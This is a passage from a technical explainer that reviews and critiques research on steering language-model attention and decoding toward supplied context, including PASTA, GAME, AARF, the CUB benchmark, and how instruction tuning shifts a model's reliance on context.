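This is good evidence that changing the attention weights in the right heads can change which statement a model follows. But the prompt also contains the old fact, and the edit almost hides it from the steered heads, so the gain may come as much from hiding the old fact as from using the new one more. The user must also know where the evidence is to mark it, which is often the hard part. The edit would favour a false statement just as strongly if the user marked one.

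The effect of steering depends on which heads are steered. When Zhang and colleagues steered every head on a task that required answers in JSON, a structured data format, LLaMA-7B did worse than without steering. Steering single heads or whole layers gave widely varying results. Steering random sets of heads, equal in number to the selected ones, would be a better control, as would equally strong steering toward a different part of the prompt, but their main comparisons include neither.

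Because total attention is fixed, giving more to the instruction leaves less for the rest of the prompt, which can also hurt accuracy. In the JSON task, the user marks the instruction, but the content of the answer comes from a biography earlier in the prompt. PASTA raised the share of valid JSON from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share with the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Steering more heads beyond a certain point also made the text less fluent. The researchers discarded results below a minimum fluency score, so the reported successes exclude repetitive, meaningless text.

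### Editing attention during a summary

Guided Attention Map Editing (GAME) needs no marked passage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, have the model write eight tokens at a time and score each chunk with a classifier trained on lookback ratios. If the score is too low, the model rewrites the chunk with edited attention:

weights = softmax(s + η Δ b)

Here s holds the head's ordinary scores, η is the strength of the edit, and b is a bias of 1/i for the token at position i. For each head, Δ is +1 if a higher lookback ratio would make the classifier rate the chunk as more faithful, −1 if less faithful, and 0 if the effect is small.

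With Llama 2 7B, the share of XSum summaries that GPT-4o judged free of hallucination rose from 49.0% to 59.0% when the bias differed between heads, but only to 53.9% when every head got the same positive bias. If the bias works as Wang and colleagues intend, raising attention to the context in every head helps about half as much as raising it in some heads and lowering it in others.

However, the formula may not raise attention to the article. With η = 1 and positions counted from the start of the prompt, the first token's score rises by 1, the tenth token's by 0.1 and the five-hundredth token's by 0.002. The first token is usually an attention sink. If it received 0.6 of a head's attention, it would receive about 0.8 after the change, and attention to everything else, including the article, would fall by half. Where Δ is −1, the first token loses attention and the article gains it. A version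 that raised all the context tokens' scores equally reached only 54.3%. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, some of the improvement may come from changing attention to the sink.

The tests on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini provide an accidental control. Wang and colleagues used the classifier trained on Llama 2 for both models. Heads with the same number in different models needn't be alike, so for Phi-3-mini the directions are close to arbitrary. The percentages of correct outputs were:

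| Dataset | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with GAME | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-mini with GAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 49.0 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 52.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 21.4 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| Natural Questions | 71.2 | 73.2 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| TriviaQA | 83.8 | 86.8 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

On the datasets other than XSum, Phi-3-mini gained about as much as Llama 2, which suggests that the learned directions mattered little there. With 1,000 examples per dataset, gains of two or three points could also be partly due to chance. If no attempt passes the threshold, GAME keeps the highest-scoring one, so some of the gain may come from selection, as in guided decoding.

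Strong edits damage the model's output. On Natural Questions, edits at a strength above 2 produced nonsense. On XSum, a uniform edit at strength 5 lowered ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary, from 0.240 to 0.083. None of the four tests uses false passages, so they can't show whether GAME makes a model easier to mislead.

### Strengthening copying heads

Sun and colleagues found that Llama 2's heads usually attended to the relevant passage even when the model hallucinated. They suspect that suppression heads sometimes remove the information afterwards. Their remedy, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), therefore scales the outputs of selected components without changing attention weights. When a token's ReDeEP score is too high, AARF multiplies the output of copying heads by a number above 1 and the output of certain late feed-forward layers by a number below 1.

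Suppose the copying heads add 1.0 to the logit of "Thursday" and the feed-forward layers add 1.2 to the logit of "Tuesday". Multiplying the heads' contribution by 1.2 and the feed-forward layers' by 0.8 changes them to 1.2 and 0.96, so "Thursday" now gets the larger increase.

Sun and colleagues report that AARF reduced hallucinations in three Llama models "to a certain extent", based on pairwise comparisons by GPT-4o. AARF changes the heads and the feed-forward layers together, so we can't tell from the comparisons which change helped. The contexts were also accurate, so the comparisons didn't test how AARF handles false ones.

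Sun and colleagues ran a separate experiment with better controls. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers and measured how much less probable truthful responses became. As a control, they did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers. They also amplified five of the late feed-forward layers tenfold, with neighbouring layers as controls. In both cases, changing the selected heads or layers had a much larger effect than changing the controls.

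Truthful answers therefore depend on the attention patterns in copying heads, but low attention in those heads may not cause most errors in normal use. Destroying the patterns would do the same damage even if the model usually made errors by attending to the right text and losing the information later.

### Steering in 2026

*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) lists later attention-steering methods, including AutoPASTA and InstA-Boost, which rescale attention during a run as PASTA does, and SEKA, which edits the keys before the model computes attention scores. Another method subtracts a baseline for each position to offset the advantage of the start and end of the input.

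According to *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), editing the full table of attention weights is incompatible with FlashAttention and can slow a model down considerably. Editing keys avoids this problem. All these methods need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't try them on the leading closed models.

### When the passage is wrong or irrelevant

If "Three" were a false number planted in the document about Argentina, context-aware decoding would make the same calculation and give the same answer. NQ-Swap counts such answers as correct, so LLaMA-30B's gain there means it gave more false answers that agree with the passage. Setiawan found that some small models already repeat planted answers most of the time.

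Later decoding methods are meant to adjust predictions only where it helps. COIECD checks for signs of a knowledge conflict and treats those cases differently. ACD uses entropy to set the mix of predictions made with and without the context, so that an irrelevant passage has less influence.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared both with five other methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and removing memory or context heads, across 11 models and three kinds of context. With relevant passages, including ones that contradict the model's memory, a model scores a point for giving the passage's answer. With irrelevant passages, it scores a point for keeping the answer it gave without any passage, even if that answer is wrong.

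No method did well on everything. On Natural Questions and DRUID, a set of real claims with evidence from the web, the average overall gain of each method was close to zero. Removing memory heads helped with conflicting passages but hurt with irrelevant ones, and ACD did the reverse. The table gives three of the best combinations of model and method on Natural Questions, all with Qwen 2.5 models:

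| Method | Model | Score on relevant passages | Score on irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32B | 74.2 | 46.3 |
| ACD | 32B, instruction-tuned | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| Separate prompts to check relevance and faithfulness | 7B, instruction-tuned | 59.1 | 73.3 |

The models differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each method, but none of these combinations is best on both measures.

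Gains also look larger on simple tests than they are. On single-sentence facts with a false detail, prompting, fine-tuning and removing memory heads all brought the models close to a perfect score for following the context. Hagström and colleagues saw no comparable gains on the two more realistic datasets. PASTA's near-perfect result comes from similarly short statements, so it may not carry over to long documents.

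*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) reports the same trade-off for methods that steer a model towards faithfulness while it runs. All of them improved accuracy when the passage contained updated information that contradicted the model's memory. Accuracy without a passage stayed about the same, and most methods did little harm to scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests. But every method significantly lowered accuracy on every model when the passage was distracting.

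### Instruction tuning can raise reliance and then lower it

Training can change attention more thoroughly than an edit, because the matrices that produce queries and keys are learned. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and good responses, makes the model rely more on supplied text at first, but the increase does not last.

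In one study, Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B were trained on three common instruction datasets and tested repeatedly during training. The tests used biographies with altered details, invented world events, and requests to end a famous saying with the wrong word. For Llama 2 on the TULU dataset, the average share of answers that followed the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. Explicit instructions to prefer the context did not prevent the decline.

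Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations by changing the training data. The model's reliance on the context still fell on questions about capitals after they removed training examples about countries and capitals, so the model wasn't just learning the tested facts. Reliance also fell when every training example came with a context. But it barely fell when they removed the quarter of those examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context.

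Their explanation depends on how large the errors are at each stage. For each example, the push on the model's weights is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. With made-up numbers:

| Training example | 1 − p at the start | 1 − p later |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is only in the context | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Answer is in the context and in memory | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Early in training, the model learns mainly from examples that need the context, so it learns to use the context. Once it can answer those, it learns mainly from the other examples, and it can improve on them by relying more on memory. Goyal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that attention to the context first rises and then falls in a one-layer transformer with one head. Average attention to the context also rose and then fell when Llama 2 was trained. They don't claim that this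 change in attention is causal, because information from the context spreads to other tokens in a deep network.

They also tried training only the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights. This might be enough to preserve the model's reliance on the context if that reliance depended mainly on attention. The method helped on the invented events but not on the biographies or the sayings, and it could lower benchmark scores. The gain on the invented events may have another cause, since freezing the other matrices also limits how many new facts the model can memorize.

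The comparison of Qwen models in *CUB* is partly consistent with this. Instruction-tuned versions were less likely to follow single sentences that contradicted their memory (a correlation of −0.36). But they did better with conflicting evidence from DRUID (0.40), where the right response is often to say that the evidence is insufficient.

### Training for more reliance on the context

One remedy is to add passages with swapped answers to the training data. When Goyal and colleagues added a set equal to 10% of the Alpaca dataset, the model followed the altered biographies more often but did no better on the sayings. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%.

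*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies how instruction-tuned models get worse at extracting information from supplied text. The 2024 version of the paper reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on a context. Marking those examples with a special indicator during training improved results on tasks that need a context. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that training Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, on context-dependent datasets made it more faithful but lowered its scores for following instructions by 37.9%.

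Newer models have this problem too. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with varying amounts of context. Training with more context raised accuracy on test questions that came with supporting passages, but generally lowered it on questions that came with no passage or with one that contradicted the correct answer.
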